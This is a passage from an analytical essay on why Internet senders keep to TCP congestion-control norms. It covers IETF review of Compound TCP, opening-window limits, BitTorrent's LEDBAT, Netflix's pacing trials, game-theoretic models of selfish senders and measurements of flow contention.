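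Floyd also presented an early draft of RFC 5033. It allowed a new algorithm to use spare capacity but not to "steal significant amounts" from standard flows. It called an algorithm suspect if, for example, a single flow using it took half a link and left each of the others with half its former share. Neither passage appears in the version that Floyd and Allman published in August. That version does list minimum requirements for wide deployment, which Floyd's slides credit to "Jitu", presumably Jitu Padhye of Microsoft Research, one of the workshop's organisers. Microsoft, which had an algorithm awaiting judgement, therefore seems to have helped write the criteria.

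In *Experimental Specification of New Congestion Control Algorithms* (July 2007), the IETF's steering group, the IESG, called it "troubling" that several widely used operating systems had adopted non-standard algorithms with little review and often no public specification. It offered a review by outside experts, followed by publication as an experimental RFC. Microsoft took part. In March 2008, slides from the reviewers, the Internet Congestion Control Research Group (ICCRG, 2008), reported an apparent consensus that Compound TCP was safe for experimental deployment on the public Internet. The reviewers had considered only safety, not performance. Microsoft had released Windows Server 2008 in February, a month before the slides.

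The formal process then stalled. Microsoft's engineers last revised their specification, *Compound TCP* (Sridharan and Tan), in November 2008. Six months later, in *Compound TCP draft*, Eddy (2009) told the IETF group responsible for TCP that the authors wanted the group to adopt the document, which it had not yet discussed. The draft eventually expired, but Microsoft kept shipping the algorithm.

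The norm probably influenced Compound TCP's design. Microsoft's *The Compound TCP for High-Speed and Long Distance Networks* advertises three properties, including "good TCP-friendliness". Outsiders could check that claim. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control Algorithms on the Windows Vista Platform* (2006) describes tests from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center across the live Internet, in which Compound TCP performed much like HighSpeed TCP, and examines ways to reduce its effect on standard traffic. *Experimental Evaluation of Delay/Loss-based TCP Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Leith, Andrew and colleagues, reports laboratory tests in which the algorithm could leave much of the link unused on fast, long paths, a fault that hurt mainly Microsoft's own customers.

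Microsoft had its own reasons to avoid an aggressive TCP, given its large share of desktop computers, so none of this shows that it would have shipped a harsher version without the IETF. The workshop is better evidence that reputation mattered, since a firm indifferent to its critics had no need to invite Floyd to its campus, though the organisers may just have wanted expert advice.

Criticism more plausibly changed behaviour in Linux. In *performance of BIC-TCP, High-Speed-TCP, H-TCP etc*, a message to the same mailing list, Leith (2006) reported that BIC and two other algorithms could completely starve flows with long round-trip times, and that new flows sometimes needed more than 100 seconds to reach a fair share. Linux replaced BIC with CUBIC that November, and the Hamilton Institute (2007), where Leith worked, noted the change in its slides. The timing suggests that published tests helped,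 but the developers may have switched because CUBIC was simpler.

### The opening window

Firms that exceeded the limit on the opening window broke a much clearer rule. In 2010 the rule allowed a server to send three packets of the usual size before the first acknowledgement arrived. Many web responses are so short that this limit largely determines how long they take. A ten-packet response takes three round trips with an opening window of three (3 packets, then 6, then 1), but only one with a window of ten. If each round trip takes a tenth of a second, the larger window saves a fifth of a second.

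In November 2010 the software developer Ben Strong published a blog post titled *Google and Microsoft Cheat on Slow-Start. Should You?* He had recorded the packets arriving from well-known sites and found that both companies' servers sent more data at the start of a connection than the standard allowed.

Google had been open about its interest in a larger window. Its engineers had proposed a limit of ten packets to the IETF earlier that year. In July, Nandita Dukkipati and colleagues published the results of large trials in *An Argument for Increasing TCP's Initial Congestion Window*. Web responses arrived about 10 per cent sooner on average, while the retransmission rate rose by 0.5 per cent, mostly because of applications that were already getting round slow start by opening several connections. The process that led to a new rule was already under way when Strong's post described the practice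 more harshly and brought it to a wider audience.

Linux adopted an initial window of ten packets as its default in 2011. The IETF followed in April 2013 with RFC 6928, an experimental specification under which senders may start with ten packets but should return to the old limit if they detect problems. The norm had changed to match the practice, and the common initial window did not return to three packets despite the accusation of cheating.

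There was a precedent for raising the limit on the opening window. Floyd's publication list, *RFCs*, includes two earlier documents on increasing it, from 1998 and 2002. She had treated the number as something the IETF could revise when the evidence supported it, and Google supplied such evidence. In practice, the norm seems to have required a public justification, which could come after deployment had begun. The limit on browser connections changed less formally. Years after browsers had gone from two connections to six, the IETF dropped the fixed number in its 2014 revision of the web standard, explaining that it had proved impractical.

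### BitTorrent's move to UDP

On 1 December 2008 the network engineer Richard Bennett warned readers of *The Register*, a technology news site, that BitTorrent had declared war on Internet calls and online games. A test version of the company's µTorrent program had begun moving file transfers from TCP to UDP. File sharing made up a large part of Internet traffic, and UDP has no congestion control, so Bennett expected the change to crowd out other users and perhaps cause another congestion collapse.

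BitTorrent rejected this. Its new protocol, µTP, ran over UDP but had its own congestion control, designed to give way to other traffic. The company's engineers had already discussed the approach at an IETF workshop that May. The IETF set up a working group on the subject and published the underlying algorithm in 2012 as RFC 6817, another experimental specification.

Bennett's criticism cannot have caused the restraint, because the design came first. BitTorrent does seem to have cared about the charge, since it answered publicly and took its algorithm through the IETF. However, it had other reasons to look considerate, because some network operators were then interfering with its traffic. Reputation can also be an unreliable control. Bennett inferred misconduct from the use of UDP, but whether µTP was harmful depended on how it responded to congestion.

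### Who could detect a violation, and who cared

An oversized opening window is easy to spot. Anyone who downloads a page and records the packets can count how many arrive before the first acknowledgement could have reached the server. An algorithm that takes too much bandwidth over a long transfer is harder to identify, because the observer must know what a standard flow would have achieved with the same losses and delays. Floyd and Fall noted that even a router carrying the traffic does not know a flow's full round-trip time.

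Researchers can test a published operating system in a laboratory, as they did with Vista, but private servers are harder to examine. By 2007 the Hamilton Institute's slides listed one of the new algorithms, FAST TCP, as proprietary, and the 2023 survey of websites did not identify the algorithms on many servers. The people who lose bandwidth have the least information. When their download slows down, they cannot tell whether the cause is an aggressive sender, a busy evening or a weak Wi-Fi signal.

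The audience for violations was therefore small, consisting mainly of researchers, IETF participants and engineers at other vendors. No firm appears to have lost customers over any of the three incidents. Even within this circle, opinions differed on how much friendliness mattered. Floyd and Fall thought that protocol designers and software vendors faced "unquantifiable social incentives" to include congestion control, but considered these insufficient. They also rejected the idea that users could discipline one another, because users know nothing about the people they compete with for bandwidth.

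### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

Some communities have governed a shared resource for centuries without a central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such cases, including Swiss pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. Congestion control meets only some of these conditions.

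| Ostrom's condition | Congestion control on the Internet |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Not met: anyone with a connection can send |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly met: RFC 9743 treats data centres separately, but most paths share general rules |
| Users can help change the rules | Met for engineers, since the IETF is open to all; ordinary users rarely take part |
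| Monitoring by users or by people answerable to them | Partly met: researchers test software and survey servers |
| Graduated sanctions | Not met |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly met: mailing lists and expert reviews, with no binding rulings |
| Outside authorities let users organise themselves | Largely met |
| Several layers of organisation in large systems | Partly met: operators run their own networks, but no layer polices congestion control in general |

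Monitoring is much weaker on the Internet than in irrigation systems where farmers take turns to draw water. There, the next farmer in line waits nearby and sees at once if a neighbour takes too long. Monitoring takes almost no effort, and the person doing it is the one who stands to lose. On the Internet, the victims cannot see who is causing the harm, and researchers who can identify the offender are seldom affected.

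The communities Ostrom studied also punished offenders, usually with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. The IETF can refuse to publish a specification, but CUBIC spread for years without a published one, and the expiry of Compound TCP's draft did not stop Microsoft from using it. The only other penalty was criticism, since operators never deployed the router controls that Floyd and Fall wanted.

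In Ostrom's account, monitoring and sanctions both deter violations and assure people who follow the rules that others are following them too, and most people will comply only while they believe this. Internet engineers had another source of assurance in a few widely shared defaults, which made most senders behave in much the same way. While that was true, the norm may have needed little enforcement. Shared defaults provide less assurance about large content providers, which choose their own algorithms and can change them without telling anyone.

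## Harm to the aggressive sender's own connection

People who lose bandwidth to an aggressive sender usually cannot tell who took it, which makes a norm of restraint hard to enforce. That difficulty matters much less if the sender mainly harms its own user's connection. A program that clogs the connection annoys the person who chose to run it, so nobody else has to monitor or punish anyone.

In 2003, Felten's readers Aaron Swartz, Wim Lewis, Mark Gritter and Seth Finkelstein argued that most congestion occurs at the ends of the Internet, either on the link to the server or on the "last mile" to the user, according to Princeton CITP's summary of the replies. Such an access link serves only one party, so any bandwidth gained there by cheating would be "stolen only from yourself". For example, if a household is uploading two files at once and one upload becomes twice as aggressive, it gets two-thirds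 of the link instead of half, slowing the other upload, but the household sends no faster overall.

Swartz, Russell Borogove and Kevin Marks added that a cheating sender can't simply transmit at full speed, because its own traffic would overload a link on the path. Felten replied that a sender could still gain by backing off more slowly than normal or by skipping slow start. His readers had explained why senders avoid overload, but he was asking why they stay TCP-friendly.

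Other readers gave different reasons why the incentive might be small. Gritter noted that most connections are too short for congestion control to affect them much. Carl Witty and Karl-Friedrich Lenz argued that the operators of big servers, who are best placed to cheat, have a business interest in a network that runs smoothly. Borogove and John Gilmore expected Internet providers to drop cheaters' packets if cheating spread, but Felten answered that a greedy user would cheat until that happened. He concluded that a mystery remained, "though it's smaller than I originally imagined", because he would expect more cheating than he saw if even some users stood to gain.

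Twenty years later, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) took a similar view of where flows compete. Large content companies now connect directly to Internet providers or place servers inside the providers' networks, and providers generally keep one customer's traffic from crowding out another's. For much of the Internet's traffic, flows could therefore compete only on the access link, where they mostly belong to the same customer. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more measurement.

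### How a full buffer delays everything behind it

A home modem stores outgoing packets in a buffer while they wait for the slower link to the provider. If the modem sends them in order of arrival, a packet that joins a full buffer must wait for everything ahead of it to leave:

delay = buffer size / link speed

A full 256 KB buffer holds 256 × 1,024 × 8 bits, or about 2.1 million, and a 1 megabit per second uplink takes 2.1 seconds to send them. While the buffer stays full, every packet leaving the house waits that long, whichever program sent it.

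| Buffer | Delay at 1 Mbit/s | Delay at 2 Mbit/s | Delay at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 KB | 0.13 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| 64 KB | 0.52 s | 0.26 s | 0.03 s |
| 256 KB | 2.1 s | 1.05 s | 0.1 s |

Measurements come close to these figures. In *Right-Sizing Cable Modem Buffers for Maximum Application Performance* (2011), White, Woundy and colleagues ran a single TCP upload over a 2 Mbit/s cable link and recorded round-trip times of 52, 200 and 1,019 milliseconds with the three buffer sizes. Most cable modems then had uplinks of 1 or 2 Mbit/s. *Bufferbloat* (Gettys and Nichols, 2012) cites a 2010 study that found 128 KB and 256 KB were the most common buffer sizes among cable customers.

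Delays of this size severely disrupt other uses of the connection. The International Telecommunication Union recommends a one-way delay below 150 milliseconds for voice calls and considers anything above 400 unacceptable. When White and colleagues ran a long-distance upload over a 1 Mbit/s uplink with a 256 KB buffer, many of their test calls could not be completed. A web page can need a dozen round trips to load, so an extra 2.1 seconds on each would add about 25 seconds.

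Jim Gettys slowed his own connection while copying 20 gigabytes from his house to MIT. The round-trip time rose from under 10 milliseconds to 1.2 seconds, the connection lost packets and web browsing became painful. When he paused the transfer to read his email, the trouble stopped almost immediately. His computer had put about 500 KB in transit, when 2.5 KB was enough to keep the path's 2 Mbit/s link busy.

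However, Gettys's computer was running CUBIC, the Linux default, so he was not cheating. Any algorithm that speeds up until it loses a packet will fill a large buffer. A Reno flow alone on the 1 Mbit/s link would let the queue fall to about half full after each loss and would add about 1.6 seconds of delay on average. A sender that cut its window by only an eighth after each loss would add about 2.0 seconds. Calls would fail in either case, so the more aggressive sender would do its user little extra harm. It would also gain nothing, because a single standard flow already fills the link.

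### The cost of resending lost packets

A sender must also resend the packets it loses. If a program sends at 2 Mbit/s into a 1 Mbit/s uplink, the modem discards about half of what arrives. The file gets through no faster than the link allows, and other programs in the house lose packets at a similar rate. White and colleagues put the packet loss limit for the best call quality at 2.5 per cent.

A large buffer also slows recovery. The receiver cannot detect a missing packet until the data queued ahead of it has crossed the link, and the replacement then has to wait in the same queue. In the 1 Mbit/s example, each wait can take about two seconds.

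A sender that ignores loss on its own access link therefore harms its own connection. A modest deviation does much less harm. In the earlier example where every sender cut its window by an eighth, the loss rate rose only to 2.3 per cent, and a single sender doing this among many standard flows would cause fewer losses. That sender could double its speed while resending only about two packets in a hundred.

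### BitTorrent's background transfers

BitTorrent chose more restraint than the IETF's norms required, and harm to its own users is a likely reason. A file-sharing program may upload for hours over the same link its user needs for calls and browsing, and Gettys and Nichols list old versions of BitTorrent among the programs that fill home buffers. The company's newer protocol, µTP, which caused alarm in 2008, uses the LEDBAT algorithm. *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)* (Shalunov, Hazel and colleagues, 2012), published as RFC 6817, specifies the algorithm.

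LEDBAT treats rising delay as a sign of congestion, which lets it slow down before the buffer overflows. The sender puts a timestamp on each packet, and the receiver reports how long the packet took to arrive. The sender takes the shortest delay of roughly the past ten minutes as the path's delay with an empty queue, and attributes anything above that to queueing. It then adjusts its window as follows:

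change per round trip, in packets = G × (T − q) / T

Here q is the measured queueing delay, T is the target delay and G is a constant no greater than 1. With G at 1 and T at 100 milliseconds, the window grows by one packet per round trip when the queue is empty, as in standard TCP. It grows by half a packet when the queueing delay is 50 milliseconds, stays the same at 100 and shrinks by one packet at 200. If a packet is lost, the sender halves its window.

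The LEDBAT specification requires a target queuing delay of 100 milliseconds or less, to stay well below the 150 recommended for calls. A much lower target would make the sender overreact to small measurement errors. On the 1 Mbit/s uplink, 100 milliseconds corresponds to about 12 KB of queued data, or 5 per cent of a 256 KB buffer. If the user starts an ordinary TCP upload, it pushes the queue far past the target, and the LEDBAT flow shrinks towards its minimum of two packets in transit. A voice call sends too little data to trigger this response, but LEDBAT should add no more than about a tenth of a second to the call's delay.

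BitTorrent lost little speed by adopting LEDBAT, which can use the whole link when no other traffic needs it. Users may well close the program if their calls keep failing, so a version that yields to other traffic might even upload more in total. BitTorrent may also have adopted LEDBAT because network operators were interfering with its traffic.

LEDBAT behaves much like standard TCP, instead of yielding to other traffic, if the buffer is too small to hold 100 milliseconds of data or the router drops packets before the queue reaches that length. A new LEDBAT flow can also measure an existing LEDBAT flow's queue as part of the path's normal delay, add its own queue on top and starve the first flow of bandwidth. Shalunov and colleagues expected small gaps in the traffic to correct this error in most cases.

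The idea spread to operating systems. Microsoft reports using LEDBAT in Windows Updates, Windows Error Reporting and OneDrive, though not necessarily by default, and Apple's source file *tcp_ledbat.c* implements an early draft of it for background transfers. Both firms supply the background tasks and the system those tasks would slow down, so they have good reason to keep the two from interfering. The IETF's *LEDBAT++* (2026), which describes a revised algorithm and was still a draft in January 2026, says that background connections should not affect "the general usability of the system".

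### Netflix's slower video downloads

Netflix found that it could send video far more slowly without making it play worse. A video player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and stores them until it needs them. If the connection is much faster than the video's bitrate (the data it uses per second of playing time), each piece arrives in a burst and the link then sits idle. These bursts can fill the queue at the bottleneck. According to Huang (2025), in *Adaptive Bitrate & Congestion Control*, Netflix's average download speed is 13 times the bitrate of its video.

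Spang, Kunamalla and colleagues (2023) designed an algorithm called *Sammy* to smooth these bursts. The player sends the server the highest speed it needs, and the server spaces out its packets to stay below that limit. The limit is about 3.5 times the bitrate when the player has little video buffered, and falls to about 2.5 times as the buffer fills. Sammy does not limit the first few seconds, so videos can start promptly.

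A server's limit on sending speed has to stay well above the video's bitrate because players use their download speed to choose picture quality. Spang (2023), in *Making video traffic a friendlier internet neighbor*, gives the example of a player that picks the highest bitrate below half its measured speed. If the server limits a 10 Mbit/s video to 15 Mbit/s, the player has to pick a bitrate below 7.5 Mbit/s, which lowers the quality.

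Netflix randomly assigned some of its traffic to Sammy and compared it with traffic using the existing algorithm. To tune the design, the researchers tried about 100 combinations of settings over roughly two weeks, using less than 1 per cent of Netflix's traffic. Together, all the experiments covered about 11,500 years of viewing.

| Measure | Change with Sammy |
|---|---|
| Download speed of each piece of video | 62% lower |
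| Retransmissions | 50% lower |
| Round-trip time | 19% lower |
| Picture quality | 0.03% higher |
| Delay before the video starts | 1% lower |
| Interruptions | No change |

Spang argues that streaming services have an incentive to be considerate, because they lose nothing by it and it improves other videos from the same service that share the link. In studies he cites, each extra second of waiting for a video to start reduced viewing by 5.8 per cent.

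Halving retransmissions saved Netflix some wasted traffic, but the improvements for viewers were tiny, so the old bursts had evidently done them little harm. The trial is better evidence that a video service loses almost nothing by restraint than that aggression had been hurting it. This may not hold for a large game download or an online backup, which finishes sooner with every increase in speed.

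In July 2025, two years after the paper appeared, Huang told an IETF meeting that Netflix was still rolling out the technique, while checking its effects on server load and phone batteries. YouTube was experimenting with similar methods and had also found them beneficial.

### Links shared with strangers

Harm to its own connection deters an aggressive sender much less when the link also carries other people's traffic. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) tested pacing, which means spreading packets evenly over each round trip instead of sending them in clumps. When paced and unpaced traffic shared a bottleneck, the paced traffic got 50 per cent less throughput than the unpaced traffic, whatever the mix, and had to resend about as many packets. When all the traffic was paced, it lost no throughput and retransmissions fell sharply. Each sender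 therefore does better without pacing, even though everyone would be better off if everyone used it.

Netflix saw a similar pattern during the COVID-19 pandemic, when streaming services lowered their bitrates to reduce traffic by about a quarter. Spang describes an experiment in which Netflix capped 95 per cent of its traffic on one of two similar, regularly congested links to the same Internet provider, and 5 per cent on the other.

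| Measure | Capped against uncapped traffic, ordinary comparison | Mostly capped link against mostly uncapped link |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time | 5–15% worse | 25% better |
| Download speed | 5% worse | 12% better |
| Delay before the video starts | No change | 10% better |

An individual session gained nothing from being capped, but Netflix benefited when it capped nearly all of its sessions on a link, evidently because it sent enough of the link's traffic to relieve the congestion by itself. The vendor-share argument therefore also applies to a single link.

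Congestion can also occur on links between networks, not just on access links. In 2014, Netflix and the American provider Comcast had a dispute over a congested link between their networks. Brown, Kothari and colleagues argue that the link simply received more traffic than it could carry, and note that the firms solved the problem by paying for more capacity.

Even congestion on a home access link need not deter a server from sending aggressively. Suppose a video service and a rival firm's download share a household's connection, and both servers have plenty of spare capacity at their own end. If the video service sends more aggressively, it takes bandwidth from its rival. The household gains nothing overall, but it doesn't choose the servers' algorithms. The argument that aggressive senders take bandwidth only from themselves works best for uploads, where the customer's own machine controls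 the sending.

An aggressive algorithm can also avoid much of the delay that its user would otherwise suffer. Google advertised BBR in 2016 with tests in which it was 2 to 25 times as fast as CUBIC and cut the median round-trip time by 53 to 80 per cent. Spang warns that such side-by-side tests can mislead, since a new algorithm may do well by taking bandwidth from the old one. But a BBR flow could take a large share of bandwidth from CUBIC without keeping a large buffer full.

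### When someone else in the house suffers

The person who starts an upload may not be the one who suffers from the delay it causes, especially if the file is large and there is no hurry. In a report from a Linux conference (*LPC*, 2011), Corbet suggests uploading a large file while somebody else at home plays a fast-paced game, and measuring the delay from the "screams of frustration". The same can happen among colleagues who share an office connection.

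A household can sometimes deal with this informally. Spang recalls downloading films in about 2007, being told to stop hogging the bandwidth, and realising that the download could run during school the next day. This fits Nagle's view that agreements to behave well would suffice in small groups.

But senders can respond to this harm only if they know what is causing it. Gettys's children often complained that the Internet was slow, and he spent hours on the phone with his provider's support line. He suspected a bad cable or lightning damage. Whenever he investigated, he stopped his transfer and the symptoms disappeared. If a networking expert could overlook the harm from his own uploads, most users probably would too. Software developers are more likely to notice because they can measure the delay and hear complaints from many customers. This may be why BitTorrent acted when its users could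 not.

The delay penalty has also shrunk on many connections, so an upload that would have disrupted a household phone call in 2011 may now go unnoticed. A full 256 KB buffer adds 2.1 seconds of delay at 1 Mbit/s but only 0.1 seconds at 20 Mbit/s. Some providers now manage their queues as well. APNIC's *Congestion Control at IETF 123* reports that Comcast cut average delay from about 150 milliseconds to about 25 by dropping packets before the buffer fills.

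## Small gains from sending more aggressively

People may also keep the standard congestion response because a more aggressive one would gain them too little to be worth the effort. In the best-known game-theoretic model of TCP, however, a selfish sender on the Internet of 2002 had a clear incentive to stop backing off. Later researchers replied that the gain was small compared with the link's capacity, and that most flows have no competing flow to take bandwidth from.

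### The TCP Game

In 2002, Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* whether the Internet would stay stable if every sender behaved selfishly. In their TCP Game, each flow sharing a bottleneck chooses how many packets to add to its window per round trip (a) and what fraction of the window to keep after a loss (b). Standard TCP sets a to 1 and b to a half. The payoff is goodput, the data a flow transfers in a given time minus whatever it had to resend, so a flow gains nothing by sending twice as many packets if half of them are repeats.

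Akella and colleagues used analysis and simulation to look for the game's Nash equilibria, and then asked how efficiently the network would run at each one. Selfish senders may reach an equilibrium at a tolerable level of aggressiveness if their own packet losses hurt them enough.

*Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) explains that how much senders suffer from losses depends on how TCP repairs them. A Reno sender that loses more than a few packets from one window has to wait for its timer to run out and then restart. Under the newer method of selective acknowledgement (SACK), the receiver reports exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can replace many missing ones without restarting. If the earlier flow, whose window had reached 24 packets, used Reno, it would wait for the timeout and then send 1, 2, 4 and 8 packets over the next four round trips,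 15 in all. With SACK, it would halve its window and send 12, 13, 14 and 15 packets over four round trips, 54 in all.

With Reno and drop-tail queues, which discard packets only when they are full, the selfish equilibria of the TCP Game were reasonably efficient. With SACK they were very inefficient, both with drop-tail queues and with RED (Random Early Detection), which starts dropping packets before the queue fills. Akella and colleagues concluded that the Internet of the past could have withstood greedy users, but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them. They also found a fairly simple remedy based on CHOKe, a scheme in which a router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. The biggest senders lose the most packets, and the router keeps no record of individual flows.

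Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, describe the SACK equilibrium in more detail. If b is fixed, a player does best by raising a without limit. If a is fixed, it does best by moving b towards 1, where it no longer slows down after a loss. If every player did this, they would in effect switch congestion control off, and the network would probably collapse. NewReno has similar equilibria. NewReno and SACK together accounted for the overwhelming majority of traffic by 2004, so the Internet's stability probably didn't come from a mix of older and newer versions.

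A later model supports the basic incentive. According to *Evolutionary game of N competing AIMD connections* (2017), the most aggressive setting is a flow's best choice whatever the others do, as long as a parameter that appears to measure its aversion to losses is small enough. In this model all flows lose packets at the same moments, and each flow's throughput is

throughput = c × (1 + b)/2 × r / R

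where c is the link's capacity, r is a/(1 − b) for the flow in question, and R is the sum of that quantity over all flows. Suppose that 100 flows share a link and one of them deviates. By doubling a, it gets 1.98 times its former throughput. By cutting its window by an eighth after a loss instead of a half, it gets 4.85 times as much. The square-root formula gave a smaller advantage for the second change, a little over double, because it assumes that a flow sending more packets also loses more of them.

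Yet SACK spread across the Internet and no collapse followed. The TCP Game correctly describes an incentive, but it also assumes that each flow chooses its own a and b selfishly, when in practice the operating system usually set both. Akella and colleagues partly recognised this. One reason they suggested for the Internet's continued stability, as Christin and colleagues report, was that users might find it technically hard to make their machines behave greedily.

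### Settling for slightly less than the best

Christin and colleagues used this difficulty to develop a theory of why the default might be stable. They were wary of the Nash equilibrium because it assumes that every player knows the whole game and takes any available gain, however small. For example, it predicts that nobody will share files on a network that doesn't reward sharing, but some people do.

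They used a looser concept, the ε-equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player could gain more than ε in payoff by changing only its own choice. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In the TCP Game with SACK, if players can change only a, the goodput of one player is

u = c·a / (A + a)

where c is again the capacity of the link and A is the sum of everyone else's increases. With n senders all using the default, a is 1 and A is n − 1, so each gets c/n. Now let one sender raise its increase from 1 to 1 + K. Its goodput becomes c(1 + K)/(n + K), and subtracting c/n gives

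gain = (cK/n) × (n − 1)/(n + K)

The last factor is always less than 1, so the gain is less than cK/n. So universal use of the default is an ε-equilibrium if ε is at least cK/n. Christin and colleagues interpret ε as including the burden of switching, such as the trouble of modifying a machine. On a link with many senders, cK/n is a small part of the capacity, so even a modest burden might deter a change.

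The table applies the formula to a link of 100 megabits per second on which one sender doubles its increase (K = 1).

| Senders on the link (n) | Speed before, Mbit/s | Speed after, Mbit/s | Gain as a share of the link | Gain as a share of the sender's own speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7% | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 18.2 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1998 | 0.0998% | 99.8% |

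With 100 senders, the gain is less than 1 per cent of the link, but the sender that deviates almost doubles its speed. A 100-megabyte file that used to take over 13 minutes now arrives in under seven. People care how long their download takes, and few know or care what fraction of the bottleneck it occupies. The bound cK/n is K times c/n, the speed that each sender already has. When K is 1, the theory therefore holds only if the switching cost exceeds the value of doubling one's speed. Adding users doesn't weaken this objection if the network's capacity grows in proportion, because c/n stays the same.

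The argument also depends heavily on the limit K. Without it, one sender could take almost the whole link, and ε would have to be as large as c. Christin and colleagues justify the limit by supposing that users cannot see the state of the network and so experiment in small steps. But in the case of 100 senders, one that raises its increase from 1 to 11 through repeated small steps goes from 1 megabit per second to 10. Someone who has already modified the machine can try a larger value with little further effort, and benefits on every later transfer.

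The effort of switching also depends on who does the work. Rewriting kernel code would have been hard for a single user in 2004, but a seller of Felten's "boosters" could have done the work once and sold the result to many customers. The popularity of download accelerators, which took almost no effort to install, fits the theory. Switching is just as easy on Linux servers, however, yet hardly any popular websites chose Scalable TCP. Their operators either saw little to gain or had some other reason not to switch.

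Christin and colleagues also anticipated the objection that near-best choices are less plausible for automated agents, which can calculate exactly, than for people. They offered the TCP example partly to answer it. But TCP is automated only in the sense that it applies a fixed rule. It does not search for a better one, so a person still has to notice the possible gain and decide to pursue it.

### Flows that have nobody to compete with

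The formulas above assume that all flows are long and would use any extra bandwidth they were given. In 2023, Brown and colleagues proposed that this is no longer common on the Internet. If so, a more aggressive algorithm usually gains nothing, and there is no need to explain why people don't use one.

They distinguish congestion from contention, a narrower condition in which the congestion control algorithms of two flows determine how much bandwidth each one gets. Contention requires both flows to wait in the same queue for the same full link, and both must have enough data to use a larger share. Thousands of short web transfers can badly congest a link between two networks without any of them contending with each other.

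Many flows fail the last condition because they are too short. *APNIC's *Underload* (2022)* brings together three sets of measurements:

| Where and when | Finding |
|---|---|
| Backbone link in Chicago, 2008 to 2016 | 85% of TCP connections carried between 100 bytes and 10 KB |
| Baidu's mobile search service, one week in 2017 | 80% of connections ended during slow start |
| Japan's WIDE backbone, 2019 to 2021 | 85.5% of connections resent nothing |

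A 10 KB transfer takes about seven packets, so a server with an opening window of ten can send them all at once and finish before it can adjust its speed. Raising the additive increase parameter a would not help a connection that ends during slow start, because it never reaches additive increase. If a connection loses no packets, it never has to halve its window, so a smaller cut would not help either.

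These figures count connections, but a few large connections can carry most of the data. If 99 connections carry 10 KB each and one carries 100 megabytes, the large one accounts for 99 per cent of the traffic, and the person waiting for it has the most to gain from cheating.

Short flows can still gain from a larger initial window, and Google and Microsoft both exceeded the old limit on its size. Large firms were evidently willing to depart from the standard where their users would notice the difference, which supports the idea that restraint persisted in other parts of the algorithm partly because the gains from abandoning it were small.

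### Flows that need no more bandwidth

Video makes up most Internet traffic, and a video player needs only enough bandwidth to keep up with playback. Brown and colleagues note that even streamed video games, the most demanding kind, use only 20 to 30 megabits per second, less than many home connections provide. They also cite measurements by Araújo and colleagues, in which less than 40 per cent of traffic was free of limits set by the application, the sending machine or the receiver.

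Suppose a household has a 100-megabit-per-second link. Three people are watching videos that need 15 megabits per second each, a fourth is on a call that needs 3, and a fifth starts downloading a game. The download will use whatever bandwidth it can get. Assume that flows share the link in proportion to their aggressiveness, except that none takes more than it needs. The table gives the download's speed in megabits per second.

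| Other traffic on the link | Standard algorithm | Twice as aggressive | Four times as aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three videos and a call | 52 | 52 | 55 |
| Three videos, a call and a second large download | 26 | 35 | 48 |

In the first case, the download already gets all the bandwidth the other programs leave unused. Making it twice as aggressive gains nothing, and making it four times as aggressive gains 7 per cent by taking bandwidth the videos need. The gains become substantial only when a second download competes for the same spare capacity.

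Because operators add capacity and keep customers' traffic apart, contention usually requires a household's own programs to demand more than its link can carry.

### How often flows compete

To see how often contention occurs, Brown and colleagues took a June 2023 sample of data from M-Lab, which publishes the results of speed tests run by Internet users. They looked for sudden changes in each flow's speed, which might mean that a rival flow had started or stopped. They first excluded flows that were unlikely to have faced competition, including those on mobile networks, which generally keep users' traffic apart. The data didn't identify mobile connections, so they assumed a flow was mobile if its round-trip time varied by at least 100 milliseconds.

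| Category | Flows |
|---|---|
| Too few measurements to analyse | 5,761 |
| Limited by the application or receiver | 4,008 |
| Probably on a mobile network | 90 |
| Remaining | 35 |

The paper gives the total as both 9,984 and 9,894, and these categories add up to 9,894. The 35 remaining flows are less than 1 per cent of either total, and most changed speed only a few times.

This is weaker evidence than the last row suggests. More than half of the sampled flows had too few measurements to reveal anything. Among the other 4,133, 97 per cent fell into the group limited by the application or receiver, which is odd, because a speed test is supposed to send as much as the connection will carry. The sorting method may be responsible, since a flow went into this group if its record showed any such limit. A flow held back briefly at the start could still have competed with another for the rest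 of the test. A steady speed doesn't rule out competition either, because two long downloads can share a link evenly throughout.

Brown and colleagues say that this kind of data cannot settle the question. The speed tests used fixed algorithms, CUBIC and BBR, so the records cannot show how much bandwidth a sender would have obtained by cheating with a more aggressive one.

They therefore proposed an active test using Nimbus, an algorithm by Goyal, Narayan and colleagues. A Nimbus sender varies its speed slightly in a regular wave and measures whether the other traffic at the bottleneck responds in the same rhythm. A long download will speed up when the Nimbus flow leaves room and slow down when the room disappears, while traffic that has no use for more bandwidth will barely change. If the test found responsive traffic on only a few paths, that would mean contention is rare.

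Brown and colleagues tested the probe on a simulated 48-megabit-per-second link, running it for 45 seconds against each of five kinds of traffic. Its readings were clearly higher for a long Reno flow and a long BBR flow, which compete for bandwidth, than for a video stream, a series of short transfers and a constant-rate flow. No one appears to have published a wider survey using this method since, so how often Internet flows compete remains unknown.

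### Where competition remains

Contention still occurs in some homes. *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, by Philip, Seshan and colleagues, gives the example of a parent whose video call drops because their spouse has started installing a software update. Brown and colleagues also mention software updates as a case where flows can compete, and suggest that the user's operating system could keep the flows apart. They leave open what happens on very slow links, which are most common in rural areas and developing countries. Where a path can hold less than one packet, repeated timeouts can leave some flows with almost no throughput for around 20 seconds.

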